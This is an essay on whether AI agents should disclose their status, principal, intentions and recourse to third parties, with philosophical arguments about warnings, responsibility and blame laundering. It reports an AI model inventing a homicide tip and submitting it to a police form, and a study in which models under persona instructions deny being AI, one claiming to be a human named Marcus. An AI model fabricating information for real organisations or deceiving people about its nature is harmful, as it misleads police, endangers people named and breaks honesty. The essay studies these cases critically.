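# Should AI agents be required to disclose themselves to the third parties they affect?

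## AI agents, the people they affect and what can be disclosed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as calling, buying, posting or driving, with little step-by-step direction. For example, a system that finds an airline's complaint form, fills it in and submits it is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the complaint is not, because its user reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that the harms of systems that only produce text are reduced because a human has to interpret the output and act on it. An agent acts without a human doing this, so it directly affects people such as clerks, shopkeepers and pedestrians who did not choose to use it.

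Whether the people behind an agent owe the third parties it affects some notice, and what that notice should cover, depends on who those third parties are and how they come across the agent, so we first need to name the parties.

### Agents, principals and third parties

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required four properties of each system instead of choosing among existing definitions. Each system had to do most of a task without continuous user input and pursue a broad goal through several steps, which in practice meant at least three uses of software tools without fresh instructions. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and adapt to different kinds of tasks.

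Requiring adaptability would exclude a driverless taxi, which only drives, and probably a program that only books tables. But adaptability hardly matters for disclosure. A pedestrian at a crossing has the same interest in what the car will do next whether or not its software can do other tasks. The broader definition above therefore does not require adaptability.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from agency law, which covers people who act for others. In the American version that Riedl and Desai describe, the relationship begins when both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything, and a court cannot punish it. Nor can it pay for exceeding its authority, as a human agent must. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who may spend $100 on a delivery spends $150,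 and has to pay the $50 difference if the extra spending was beyond the agent's authority. "Principal" is still a useful term for AI agents because it identifies the party that someone with a complaint will want to turn to.

The EU's AI Act adds two roles. A provider puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. So somebody who sends an agent to book a birthday dinner is a principal but not a deployer, while an events company that does the same for its clients is both. One organisation can hold every role at once.

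A third party is anyone whom an agent affects and who is neither its provider, its deployer nor its principal. Third parties differ a good deal in how they meet the agent:

- An addressee is a third party with whom the agent communicates or deals directly, such as the person who picks up the phone.
- A bystander shares a space with the agent and is exposed to its actions there, as a pedestrian is to a car.
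- An absent party feels the effects of something the agent does elsewhere and never meets it.

### Three cases

When a driverless taxi approaches a crossing, a waiting pedestrian has no driver to look to for the eye contact, nod or wave she might seek from a human driver. She is a bystander who did not order the taxi or agree to anything, and she has perhaps two seconds to decide whether to step out. The principal is harder to identify, because the passenger chose the destination but the company that runs the service controls how the car drives.

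In the second case, an agent phones a restaurant for a customer who wants a table for four at eight o'clock or, in a variant, a lower price for a party of twenty. The employee who answers is an addressee who has more time than the pedestrian and can ask questions. There may also be absent parties. If the agent reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four an hour before dinner, other diners will have been unable to book those tables and won't know why.

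In the third case, which actually happened, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a tip about an unsolved homicide to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information from the public. It sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had set the model to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

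The tip began "I may have information regarding this case". It described a sighting of "someone matching the description" near a street that appeared on the page, and asked the police to make contact if this was relevant. The model had invented all of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that the website gave no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

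Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company notified them nine days later, on October 7; Anthropic gives the date as October 8. The department checked the site's tip records only after it was notified. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department found the message marked as spam and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to police. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to know whether a filter worked well or the message was stopped by luck.

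Anthropic and the police described the event differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" as one of four categories of behaviour, and says the cases the company had found so far in these categories "had minimal real-world impact". In Anthropic's view, Claude seemed to have written the tip as example content for its task, not to mislead anyone in pursuit of a goal. The police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", and objected that an AI system had presented fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

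That last objection is about disclosure, and a line on the form stating that an AI had written the tip would have answered it. The line would not have made the tip true, and the city would still have had nobody to call in July unless the line also named Anthropic.

Instructions often have gaps like this one because nobody can list every forbidden act in advance. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law deals with this by letting human agents act on what they can "reasonably understand" their task to allow. A temp given Anthropic's list would probably have understood that inventing evidence in a murder inquiry was not allowed, though no item on the list covered it. When an AI agent gets this wrong, it can harm someone who had no part in writing the instructions.

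In Philadelphia, Anthropic was the provider, deployer and principal, since it made the model, ran the test and wanted the results. The police were the addressees. The victim's family and anyone the police might have come to suspect were absent parties. The tip named no one, but if it had named a neighbour, that person would have learned of the accusation only when a detective came to the door, if at all. A label on the form would not have reached the neighbour, who would never have seen the form.

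### Four kinds of disclosure

A person affected by an AI agent might want to know at least four things, and the agent can disclose any one of them without the others. People often talk about disclosure as if it were a single act, usually an announcement that the speaker is an AI.

A status disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI or an automated machine. It could be the agent's first sentence on a phone call, or a coloured lamp on a self-driving taxi or lettering on its door. The disclosure helps only if the recipient knows how to treat an AI differently. The restaurant employee might repeat the booking back with more care, ask for a human, or hang up. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not make even this disclosure by default.

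An intention signal shows what a machine has perceived or will do in the next few moments, for instance "I am stopping". "Intention" here means a planned step and does not imply that the machine has a mind. Vehicles usually signal through an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, text or symbols to address other road users. An agent on the phone can similarly announce that it will ring two more restaurants before it confirms. The information is soon out of date, so a signal that a car is yielding is no longer useful once the car has moved off.

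A principal disclosure identifies the person or organization that an AI agent acts for and that answers for it. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected this issue, which they call the disclosure problem. In agency law, a third party needs to know that a principal exists to judge whether to do business with them. Disclosure also helps put liability on the right party in a dispute. A restaurant, for example, could use the principal's name to recognize a customer with a history of no-shows.

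An AI agent can accurately name the person it acts for and still leave out another interest it serves. Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who asks an agent for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. If such an agent gave a seller only the shopper's name, it would conceal its company's interest in the sale.

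A recourse disclosure explains how to refuse, stop, correct or complain about the agent. It could be a phone number on a self-driving taxi's door, or a phrase that ends a call and prevents the agent from calling again. Knowing how to do these things is separate from knowing who the principal is. A pedestrian can read a company's name on a car and not know how to report that it drove through a crossing, and a restaurant can opt out of an agent's calls without learning which customer the agent was calling for. A recourse disclosure is useful only if the recourse works, which for a complaints number means that someone answers it.

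### Who can receive which disclosure

The table sets the three kinds of third party against the four kinds of disclosure.

| | Status: is this an AI? | Intention: what will it do next? | Principal: who answers for it? | Recourse: how can I object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** (restaurant employee, police tip line) | Yes, at first contact. Can check the message more carefully, ask for a human or refuse to deal. | Yes, if the agent announces its next step. Can object before it happens. | Yes. Can decide whether to deal, and knows whom to pursue later. | Yes. Can opt out, correct a booking or have a false message withdrawn. |
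| **Bystander** (pedestrian) | Yes, if the label is in view. Can keep a distance or stop looking for a driver. | Yes, if the signal is visible and clear in time. Can cross or wait. | Partly, from a name or number plate. Mostly of use after the event. | Partly, from a number on the vehicle. Can report it afterwards, but cannot stop the car with it. |
| **Absent party** (person named in a false tip) | Not directly. An addressee who sees the label may discount the message. | No. Has no reason to be watching. | Only if someone keeps a record and passes it on. Can then seek a remedy. | Only if someone notifies them. Can then ask for a correction. |

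The addressee is by far the best placed to benefit from disclosure. The usual picture of disclosure, a bot that introduces itself, fits the addressee almost exactly but fits the others less well. For the pedestrian, the usefulness of a disclosure depends almost entirely on timing. An intention signal can help her before the taxi arrives, whereas the name of the operating company is useful only if something goes wrong.

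An absent party can benefit from a status disclosure only through somebody else. A detective who reads that an AI wrote a tip may treat it with suspicion and so spare the person it names. But this protection depends on the detective's judgement, and the named person can't see whether it works or correct it when it fails. A record that ties the message to a principal, together with some duty to tell the named person about it, would help them directly. Learning where a message came from can take a long time, even when the principal is a large company that reports on itself. In the Philadelphia case, the police had the message in their own records but waited 81 days to learn its source.

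Whether a disclosure is useful to someone is also a separate question from whether she is responsible for acting on it. Suppose a taxi is clearly labelled as self-driving. A pedestrian reads the label, steps out as she would have done in front of any car, and is hit. The label did not change what she did, but the company's lawyers may argue that she knew what she was facing and should bear part of the loss. Suppose instead that the taxi shows a light when it is not going to stop, and pedestrians who see it stay on the kerb. The light prevents injuries, but it may not change the company's liability for those that still occur.

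A disclosure may change what people do, and it may also change who is held responsible for harm. Researchers can study the first effect by observing people at crossings and on the phone, with and without the disclosure. The second depends on courts, legislators and whom ordinary people blame, and a good result on the first does not settle it. The term "blame laundering" describes the worrying case, in which a disclosure reduces the discloser's responsibility for a harm without making people better able to avoid it.

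## When a warning makes the warned person responsible

The lawyers for the labelled taxi rely on the idea that someone who knew about a danger and went ahead has only herself to blame. That is sometimes true, but whether it is true of someone who saw a label depends partly on what kind of statement the label is, since telling people something can change what they are owed in different ways.

### Notice, warning, invitation and consent

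A notice informs people of a fact that may affect them. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that his gym writes to tell him it is closing and will give away anything still in members' lockers after a set date. He means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet, but forgets and loses them.

A warning, such as a sign on the fence around contaminated ground, identifies a danger so that people can avoid it. An invitation signals that people may go ahead, and usually implies that it is safe, as when a driver waves a pedestrian across the road. Consent is an act by the recipient. In another of Scanlon's examples, a climber consents by signing a waiver that says he understands the risks and will not hold the gym liable for injuries unless it was negligent.

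The words "self-driving" on a taxi door are a notice. They do not mention a danger, and a pedestrian who reads them has not agreed to anything. An agent that tells a restaurant employee "I am an AI and I sometimes get times wrong" has given a warning. A light on the taxi that means "I am stopping" is close to an invitation to cross, and if the taxi then moves off, the company is more responsible because it showed the light.

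The locker example suggests that people can lose a claim without consenting. Scanlon never decided to give up his racquet, yet the gym's owners did nothing wrong in giving it away. He argues that having a choice is what matters, whether or not he consciously made one. The waiver may bind even a climber who didn't read it because he was trying to impress a companion, provided he should have realised what he was signing.

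This has limits. Suppose someone clicks "Agree" on a software update whose small print gives half of his lifetime income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks the user need not worry, because nobody could reasonably expect him to know that. When the stakes are very high, perhaps only conscious and explicit agreement is enough. So a letter may be enough warning when someone stands to lose a racquet, but it does not follow that lettering on a door is enough when someone stands to lose the use of a leg.

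### To blame, on duty, or out of pocket

"Responsible" can mean that someone is to blame, has a duty to take care, or has to bear a loss. A person can be responsible in one of these ways and not the others. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), retell a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe, and a court convicts him of criminal negligence. His employer, who may have done nothing wrong, has to pay for the lost lives and property.

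A disclosure can affect each of these separately. It can give the recipient a new duty, such as reading a booking back to an AI caller. It can also expose her to blame, because people are morally responsible only for what they were in a position to know about, as Rubel and colleagues point out. But the taxi company's lawyers also want the pedestrian to bear the loss.

Philosophers call this "substantive responsibility". *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* (Stemplowska, 2021) defines a person as substantively responsible for an outcome when they have no complaint against others that it arose. That person may still have a claim to help. For example, a pedestrian with no complaint about being hit could still be entitled to an ambulance and a hospital bed.

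### Scanlon's hazardous-waste case

The best-known example in this debate comes from Scanlon's 1988 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*. Town officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near homes, or it will seep into the water supply. Moving it will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who are outdoors nearby. The officials choose a remote disposal site, fence both sites and put up large signs. They wet the waste down and carry it in covered trucks when few people are about. They also tell residents to stay indoors, through newspapers, mailings, radio, television and sound trucks.

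Some people come to harm anyway. One man never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but is curious to see the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Scanlon returned to the case in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

The woman seems responsible for her injury in a way that the man is not. One explanation, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, is that she gave up her right to complain when she knowingly chose to go in. Lawyers express this idea with the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, "a willing person suffers no wrong."

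Scanlon rejects this explanation. His own "value of choice" account starts from the reasons people have for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. A diner wants to order her own food because she knows what she likes. A husband wants to pick the anniversary present himself because the gift then means more. Adults also want to make the choices that others expect competent adults to make. Nobody wants the option of breathing toxic dust, so in the waste case having a choice is valuable only because it helps people avoid harm. The warning is therefore one protection among several, like the fence and the covered trucks. The woman has no complaint because the town gave her all the protection she could reasonably ask for, not because she chose to climb the fence.

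To support this, Scanlon adds the case of a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, yet Scanlon thinks he has no more complaint than the woman does. Scanlon also points out that people know they often choose badly and can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

Both views imply that the woman has no complaint, but they would differ if the town had done less. Suppose the officials had put up signs but, to save money, left out the fence, the guards and the truck covers. On the Forfeiture View, a woman who read the sign and walked in would still have no complaint. On Scanlon's view, she would have one unless signs alone were enough, given what the other precautions would have cost. A company that labels its AI agent instead of making it safer is in the same position as a town that only puts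 up signs.

The waste is also easier to avoid than the taxi. Scanlon notes that the town's policy creates an area people can no longer enter safely, and that its defenders have to justify this too. The officials keep that area small and away from places where people need to go. Driverless taxis use the same streets as everybody else, so telling an injured pedestrian that she could have kept away is much less persuasive.

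### Warnings that do not protect

A difficulty for Scanlon's account is that the curious woman would have been safer if nobody had warned her about the waste. Voorhoeve bases his criticism on this fact in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2008).

In Voorhoeve's version, the officials choose between two campaigns. Under "Inform Everyone", a plain warning reaches the whole town, but it draws one person, Curious, to the site, where she develops incurable emphysema. Under "Vivid Warning", the officials use alarming images that persuade everybody who sees them. The images cost more, so the warning never reaches one person, Walker, who goes for a stroll and suffers equally serious harm. Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone, because Curious, unlike Walker, could have avoided the harm. But if a warning matters only as a protection, it is hard to see how Curious benefited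 from hers.

Scanlon answered in the 1998 book that people in general have reason to want such warnings, even if this woman's warning left her worse off. Voorhoeve replies that officials who can predict how a population will respond ought to use that knowledge. Governments already do this when they replace written warnings on cigarette packets with pictures.

The Forfeiture View does worse in a variant that Voorhoeve calls "Low Emissions". The officials cover the waste so well that exposure causes only a week's cough, but then they can't afford to warn everybody. Walker gets the cough, and Curious stays at home because there is nothing to see. Someone who holds the Forfeiture View has to prefer Inform Everyone, because Walker could complain about his cough but Curious could not complain about her ruined lungs, and that preference seems plainly wrong. Voorhoeve concludes that we should judge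 people's opportunities both by what they could achieve with them and by how likely they are to choose well.

In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) answers that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism handles risk, not about the value of choice. Contractualism is Scanlon's wider theory, on which an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This reply may defend the value of choice against the example, but the officials still have to decide which campaign to run.

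Stemplowska, who had joined the debate with *Harmful Choices* (2013), goes further than Voorhoeve and denies that Curious is responsible for her fate merely because the officials warned her. Some people will predictably ignore a warning. In 2010, when a tsunami from Chile was due to reach Sydney, live television showed hundreds of people waiting for it on the beaches, and some swam out. Stemplowska also imagines a vaccine that always prevents a disease but gives 5% of people suicidal thoughts that lead to their deaths. She argues that those people would have a complaint even if nobody could have known in advance who they were, and the case of people who are drawn into danger by a warning is similar.

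Stemplowska proposes that people are responsible for harm they bring on themselves when they act with disregard for the costs to others. A teenager who jumps in front of driverless taxis for fun, expecting other people to pay if a stunt goes wrong, would be responsible for any resulting injuries, but a pedestrian who misunderstands a label would not. Stemplowska assumes throughout that earlier causes make all our choices inevitable. Many readers will not accept this assumption, but her point about predictable responses does not depend on it.

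That point matters more for companies than for Scanlon's officials, who move the waste only once. A company with thousands of taxis can find out how pedestrians respond to its labels. If it learns that a label makes some pedestrians bolder, it can no longer defend the label to them by saying that most pedestrians like to be told.

### Foreseeing a risk is not agreeing to it

The taxi company might reply that everybody now knows about driverless cars, so anyone who walks near them accepts the risk. The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked a similar argument in her defence of abortion, that a woman who has sex knowing she may become pregnant gives the fetus a right to use her body. Thomson compared her to someone who opens a window to air a stuffy room, and a burglar climbs in. She opened the window voluntarily, knowing that burglars exist, but it would be absurd to say that he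 may now stay. It would be even more absurd if she had fitted bars and he got in because one was defective. She could have kept her windows sealed, but that doesn't give him a right to stay, since people could likewise avoid almost any harm by never leaving home without an army.

In the same way, a pedestrian who goes for a walk knowing that driverless taxis make mistakes has not given anyone permission to hit her. The comparison isn't exact, because a burglar has no right to be in the house while the taxi is allowed on the road, and Thomson was asking what the intruder may do, not who should pay for the damage. Her example shows that knowing something could happen is very different from agreeing to it, but it does not show that the company must pay for every collision.

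### The argument in four premises

A better argument for shifting the loss would draw on both Scanlon and the Forfeiture View:

1. The discloser told the person.
2. She understood the particular risk that later harmed her.
3. She had a reasonable alternative to running that risk.
4. The discloser had already taken the precautions it owed her.

Therefore, she has no complaint against the discloser and has to bear the loss.

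Someone who believes in forfeiture would drop the premise about precautions. Scanlon insists on it, but instead of proof that the warned person understood the risk, he would accept that she *should* have understood it. If any premise fails, the disclosure does not shift the loss to her, though the discloser may still owe nothing for some other reason. As Stemplowska observes, people sometimes have no complaint even without a warning, because protecting them would have burdened others too much.

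A warning can shift a loss to someone only if it reaches her. The restaurant employee gets the warning because she hears the agent's first sentence. The pedestrian learns that the taxi is driverless only if the label faces her, she is looking at it and there is enough light. A blind man or a small child may not learn it at all. The person named in a false tip never sees the label, so even a well-worded one can't shift a loss to her.

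**Did she understand the particular risk?** A pedestrian who reads "self-driving" on a taxi learns what kind of car it is, but not how it might come to hit her. Its sensors might miss her behind a parked van, or its software might misjudge her speed. She might even reasonably take the label to mean that the car is safe, since otherwise nobody would let it on the road. The restaurant employee can guess that an AI may mishear a time, but she has no reason to guess that it has booked tables at four other restaurants for the same evening. A neighbour named in the false tip can't understand the risk at all, because nobody has told her about it.

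**Did the warned person have a reasonable alternative?** If the pedestrian can see that this taxi is not going to stop, she can wait a few seconds for it to pass. If every taxi carries the same label, she cannot tell which one to wait for, so to be safe she would have to let all of them pass on every walk. The restaurant can hang up, but it would lose a table of four, or a party of twenty in the variant. Reading the booking back is a much smaller burden and deals with misheard times, though not with the extra bookings. The neighbour has no alternative, because she cannot avoid an accusation she has never heard of.

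**Had the discloser taken the precautions it owed?** The answer doesn't depend on what the recipient knew. The taxi company owes pedestrians working brakes and a sensible speed near crossings, whatever is painted on the door. Someone who sends an agent to book a table owes restaurants some control over how many tables it holds. In the Philadelphia case, a rule against sending invented information to real organisations would have protected both the police and anyone the tip might have named. A label would not have replaced that rule, though labels are so easy to add that it is tempting to rely on them instead.

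All four premises can hold together, but only in fairly narrow circumstances. They do when a pedestrian sees a clear signal that a well-designed taxi is not stopping, has time to wait, and steps out anyway. They also do when a restaurant gets a specific warning about times from an agent whose makers have done what they can to get times right, and doesn't bother to check the booking.

### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

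The warned person can be more to blame without the company being any less to blame. Suppose a company's agent sends the police a false tip, clearly marked as written by an AI, and a detective arrests the person it names without checking anything. The detective is badly at fault. But the company is as much to blame as it would have been if a blameless clerk had passed the tip along, because it did the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases.

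A company's part in causing an accident can be smaller in some cases than in others. A taxi might brake slightly late and hit a pedestrian who stepped out while looking at her phone. The late braking was only part of the cause, because it would have been harmless if she had not stepped out. The same would be true if she had slipped on ice, though then there would be nobody else to blame. The company's part is smaller because late braking alone was not enough to cause the accident, regardless of whether the pedestrian was at fault.

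Giving one person a duty to take care does not reduce anyone else's. Drivers and pedestrians both have to look where they are going, and neither has to look less carefully because the other is looking too. Similarly, if disclosure gives an employee reason to read bookings back to an AI agent, the agent's provider still has a duty to make the agent accurate.

Losses, however, do add up to a fixed sum. If a hospital bill is $20,000 and the pedestrian has to pay $5,000 of it, only $15,000 is left for the company or anyone else to pay. The legal defence of assumed risk and rules that divide damages by fault are ways of splitting this sum.

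This explains why blaming the victim can be so useful to a company. The pedestrian may have been careless, and that may be a good reason for her to bear some of the loss. Her carelessness does not make the company any less careless, but people who see responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided may think it does. Experiments are needed to find out how often people reason this way.

### A test for blame laundering

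Rubel and colleagues describe a related wrong that they call "agency laundering". In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject called phlogiston studies. She has the power to do it herself, but she wants to avoid angering the colleagues who teach it. So she hands the decision to a committee she knows will vote for abolition, and afterwards says the committee decided.

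The definition has five conditions. First, a person is morally responsible for some matter. Second, she ensures that another person or process plays a causal part in it. Third, she credits that person or process with a quality such as neutrality or reliability. Fourth, this obscures her own causal part. Fifth, as a result, she fails to account properly for what happens.

Blame laundering through disclosure doesn't require her to obscure anything. The taxi really is self-driving, and the company's name may be on the door. The pedestrian's choice does the work that the committee did for the head of department, by giving everyone somebody else to look at. We therefore cannot detect blame laundering by asking whether the disclosure was honest. The premises about telling, understanding and alternatives suggest a better test. A disclosure launders blame for a harm if the discloser relies on it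 to answer for less or pay less, and at least one of the following is true:

- The disclosure did not reach the harmed person in time for her to act on it.
- A reasonable person in her position could not have learned from it about the danger that harmed her.
- She could not have avoided that danger at a cost that it was fair to ask of her.

Relying on a disclosure can mean citing it in court or in a press statement, or dropping a safety measure because the label is there. A useless label that nobody relies on in any of these ways may be wasteful, but it does not shift blame. A company can shift blame without intending to, because an injured pedestrian is no better off if the company sincerely believed in its label.

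The test leaves out the premise about precautions because failing to take precautions is a separate fault. Suppose a taxi has worn brakes and a large sign saying "Bad brakes, keep back". If the sign gives pedestrians a real way to avoid being hit, it passes the test and does not launder blame. The company should still compensate the people it hits, because it owed them working brakes. So a disclosure that passes the test does not automatically shift the loss to the people it warned.

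The same disclosure can also make one person responsible but not another. An AI label on a false tip gives the police a fair chance to check it, but a company that cited the label in answer to the neighbour's complaint would be using it to evade blame. At the restaurant, a warning about times may be a fair answer to a complaint about a misheard booking, but not to one about five tables booked for one dinner.

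Where there are figures, a rough check is to compare the number of injuries, and who pays for them, with and without the disclosure. If the number stays the same and the discloser pays less, the disclosure has only moved the cost. A fall in the number is good, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for each remaining injury. A light on a taxi may prevent many injuries among people who can see it, but if the taxi hits a blind man, the company can't use the light as a reason to blame him.

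## Is there a right to know that one is dealing with an AI?

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played software developers two recordings of an AI system called Duplex phoning a hair salon to make an appointment and a restaurant to book a table. Duplex had a convincing human voice and said "um" and "uh". According to Inquirer's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018), the staff evidently didn't realise they were talking to software.

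The developers cheered, but many other people objected. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying", partly because Google had added hesitations that would deceive the person on the line. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, reports that Google promised within days to build disclosure into the product.

Duplex is a hard case because the calls seem to have harmed nobody. The salon got a customer, and the receptionist was in no danger. If Google still did something wrong, people must have some claim to know that a caller is an AI even when knowing would not protect them. There are three main arguments that they do.

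### Concealment as deception

1. An agent that talks like a person, and does not say what it is, leads the addressee to believe that she is talking to a person.
2. The people who built or sent the agent know that she will believe this.
3. Knowingly giving someone a false belief is wrong, unless she has agreed to it or there is a good enough reason for it.

Therefore, the agent should say what it is, unless there is such a reason.

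The exception matters because few people think that deception is always wrong. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, says that a robot that pretends to care is deceptive, but allows that a large enough gain could outweigh the deception. Such a gain is hard to find in the Duplex calls. The customer saves as much time if the agent begins by saying that it is an AI, unless the salon then hangs up. If the agent hides that it is an AI to prevent this, the deception is useful only because it keeps people on the line who would have refused the call.

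Google could reply that Duplex never said it was human. Callers don't have to correct every assumption that people make about them, and a pleasant voice is easier to listen to than a robotic one. Duplex's "ums" weaken this reply. Google's engineers explained that people often make these sounds while gathering their thoughts, but that is why a receptionist who hears them will imagine a person thinking.

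Another reply is that the salon would have taken the booking anyway. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which classifies the ways that AI systems can wrong people, defines deception as shaping someone's information so that she chooses what the deceiver prefers instead of what she prefers. By that definition, Duplex may not have deceived anyone. But the definition seems too narrow, since someone who lies to a friend about how well the friend sings has deceived him even if he would have sung anyway. The reply does show that the wrong was small. The argument for disclosure also doesn't always require an announcement, because an obviously mechanical voice would not mislead anyone.

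### Knowing how to treat the other side

The second argument is about autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A false belief about something relevant to a decision makes the decision less autonomous.
2. Whether the other side is human is relevant to many of the decisions people make in a conversation.
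3. People who talk to an undisclosed AI often reasonably believe that it is human.

Therefore, failing to disclose an AI makes people less autonomous.

Marchegiani offers two tests of whether a fact is relevant. Under the intention test, a fact is relevant if someone has to be right about it for her choice to match her intention. A passenger who wants to go to Oxford but mistakenly boards a train to Cambridge fails to do what she intended. If she boards the right train but wrongly thinks it continues to Manchester, her mistake doesn't matter. Under the materiality test, which comes from a British ruling on medical consent, a fact is relevant if a reasonable person in the same position would take it into account.

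In Marchegiani's main example, Smith reports a spam post through a website's help chat and patiently answers an AI's questions. She is polite because she doesn't want to offend anyone, but there is nobody to offend. She may also reveal more about herself than she would if she knew it was an AI, because people expect human listeners to forget details and use judgement about what they repeat.

The materiality test seems to require too much disclosure. A salon owner might reasonably consider whether a caller tips well or often cancels, but callers don't have to volunteer either fact. Patients have a right to material information partly because a doctor is about to do something to their bodies. Marchegiani answers that AI companies, like doctors, know things that the people they deal with can't reasonably find out, but a caller who knows they tip badly also knows something the salon owner can't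 reasonably find out.

A better answer is that being human is a special kind of fact about a caller, because much of ordinary courtesy assumes that somebody on the line has feelings to consider. When a restaurant employee apologises at length to Duplex for having no table at eight, she is trying to be kind to a person who does not exist. This matters more in a long or personal conversation than in a one-minute booking, where she mostly wants to fill a table and succeeds.

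### Refusing to give time or sympathy to a machine

1. Beyond what they owe to others, people may decide for themselves who gets their time and sympathy.
2. Some people would rather not give these to a machine, and they don't need a further reason.
3. They can't refuse a machine if they don't know that it is one.

Therefore, people should know when they are dealing with a machine.

*Human participants in AI research* (2023) makes a similar argument about experiments. It says that people should be able to choose whether and how to engage with AI, and that many may not want to support the development of new systems. Focus group participants in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) thought that respecting people's dignity included making sure that robots did not trick them.

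The restaurant employee's case is a problem for this argument. Her employer pays her to answer the phone, so she is not entirely free to withhold her time during a shift. If she hangs up on a customer's agent, she also turns away a real person who wants dinner.

However, these points count against a right to refuse more than a right to know. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) lists the two rights separately, and its right to refuse covers only interactions that could damage human dignity. An employee who has to take the call can still skip the small talk if she knows that the caller is an AI. Someone who gets a sales call at home owes the caller nothing, so she can hang up when she learns that it is an AI.

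The Duplex calls were not a serious wrong under any of the three arguments. But one sentence of disclosure at the start of each call would have satisfied all three, and ignoring even a minor claim is hard to excuse when respecting it takes so little effort. If Google owes the restaurant that disclosure, making it does not entitle Google to anything in return, such as being excused when Duplex books the wrong night.

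### What people say they want

The arguments apply less well to people whom an AI affects but does not address. A driverless taxi doesn't talk to pedestrians or pretend to have a driver, though a pedestrian might wave to it thinking that someone is driving. Still, large majorities want to know when a car is driving itself.

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 members of the British public in late 2021, and 86% agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself". In a similar American survey of 1,890 people a few months later, 78% agreed.

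Tennant and colleagues also put the question to 80 people whom they loosely call experts, about three-quarters of whom had some role in developing self-driving cars. Only 46% agreed. The researchers recruited this group through their own contacts and two Reddit forums, and almost 90% were men, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But 77% rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate self-driving vehicles, so the group was not simply against rules for the industry. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, suggests a reason for the disagreement in a passage quoted in *Debate worth having*, a post by the mapping company HERE. An engineer may think only the car's behaviour matters, while other people want to know who or what is in control.

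The public's answers don't show that people believe in a right to know apart from safety. In the British survey, 55% said they would be uncomfortable using the roads alongside self-driving vehicles, and many of them may have wanted a label so they could keep away. People can also easily agree that something "must be clear" when the question mentions no drawbacks. The survey does show that developers can't assume the public shares their view of what is worth disclosing.

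### At the outset or when asked

An agent could say that it is an AI at the start of a conversation, or only when somebody asks. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models should at least say so when asked. Under this proposal, an AI companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but it must tell the truth when asked "Are you a human?"

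The researchers want developers to build this behaviour into the model itself, because a company that uses the model can leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. Regular reminders would also spoil role-play for people who have chosen it. The researchers considered a standard "safe phrase" that would always make an AI identify itself, but it would help only people who knew it, and fraudsters would know which words to train a model to ignore.

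To see whether existing models already behaved this way, they tested six in text. They asked each model about its identity in 20 ways, under 35 sets of standing instructions like those a company gives a model before it talks to anyone. With ten repeats, this came to 7,000 tests per model. Evasive answers counted as failures.

| Standing instructions | How often the models said they were AI |
|---|---|
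| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always in most models, much less often in Hume's EVI |
| Play a person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time in most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play the person and never say you are an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time in every model |
| The same, with "Always disclose you are AI when asked" placed first | Less than 25% of the time |

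One model answered that it was Marcus, "just a regular guy". Gausen and colleagues also tested two of the models with spoken questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified itself as an AI more often in speech than in text, while the results for EVI were mixed.

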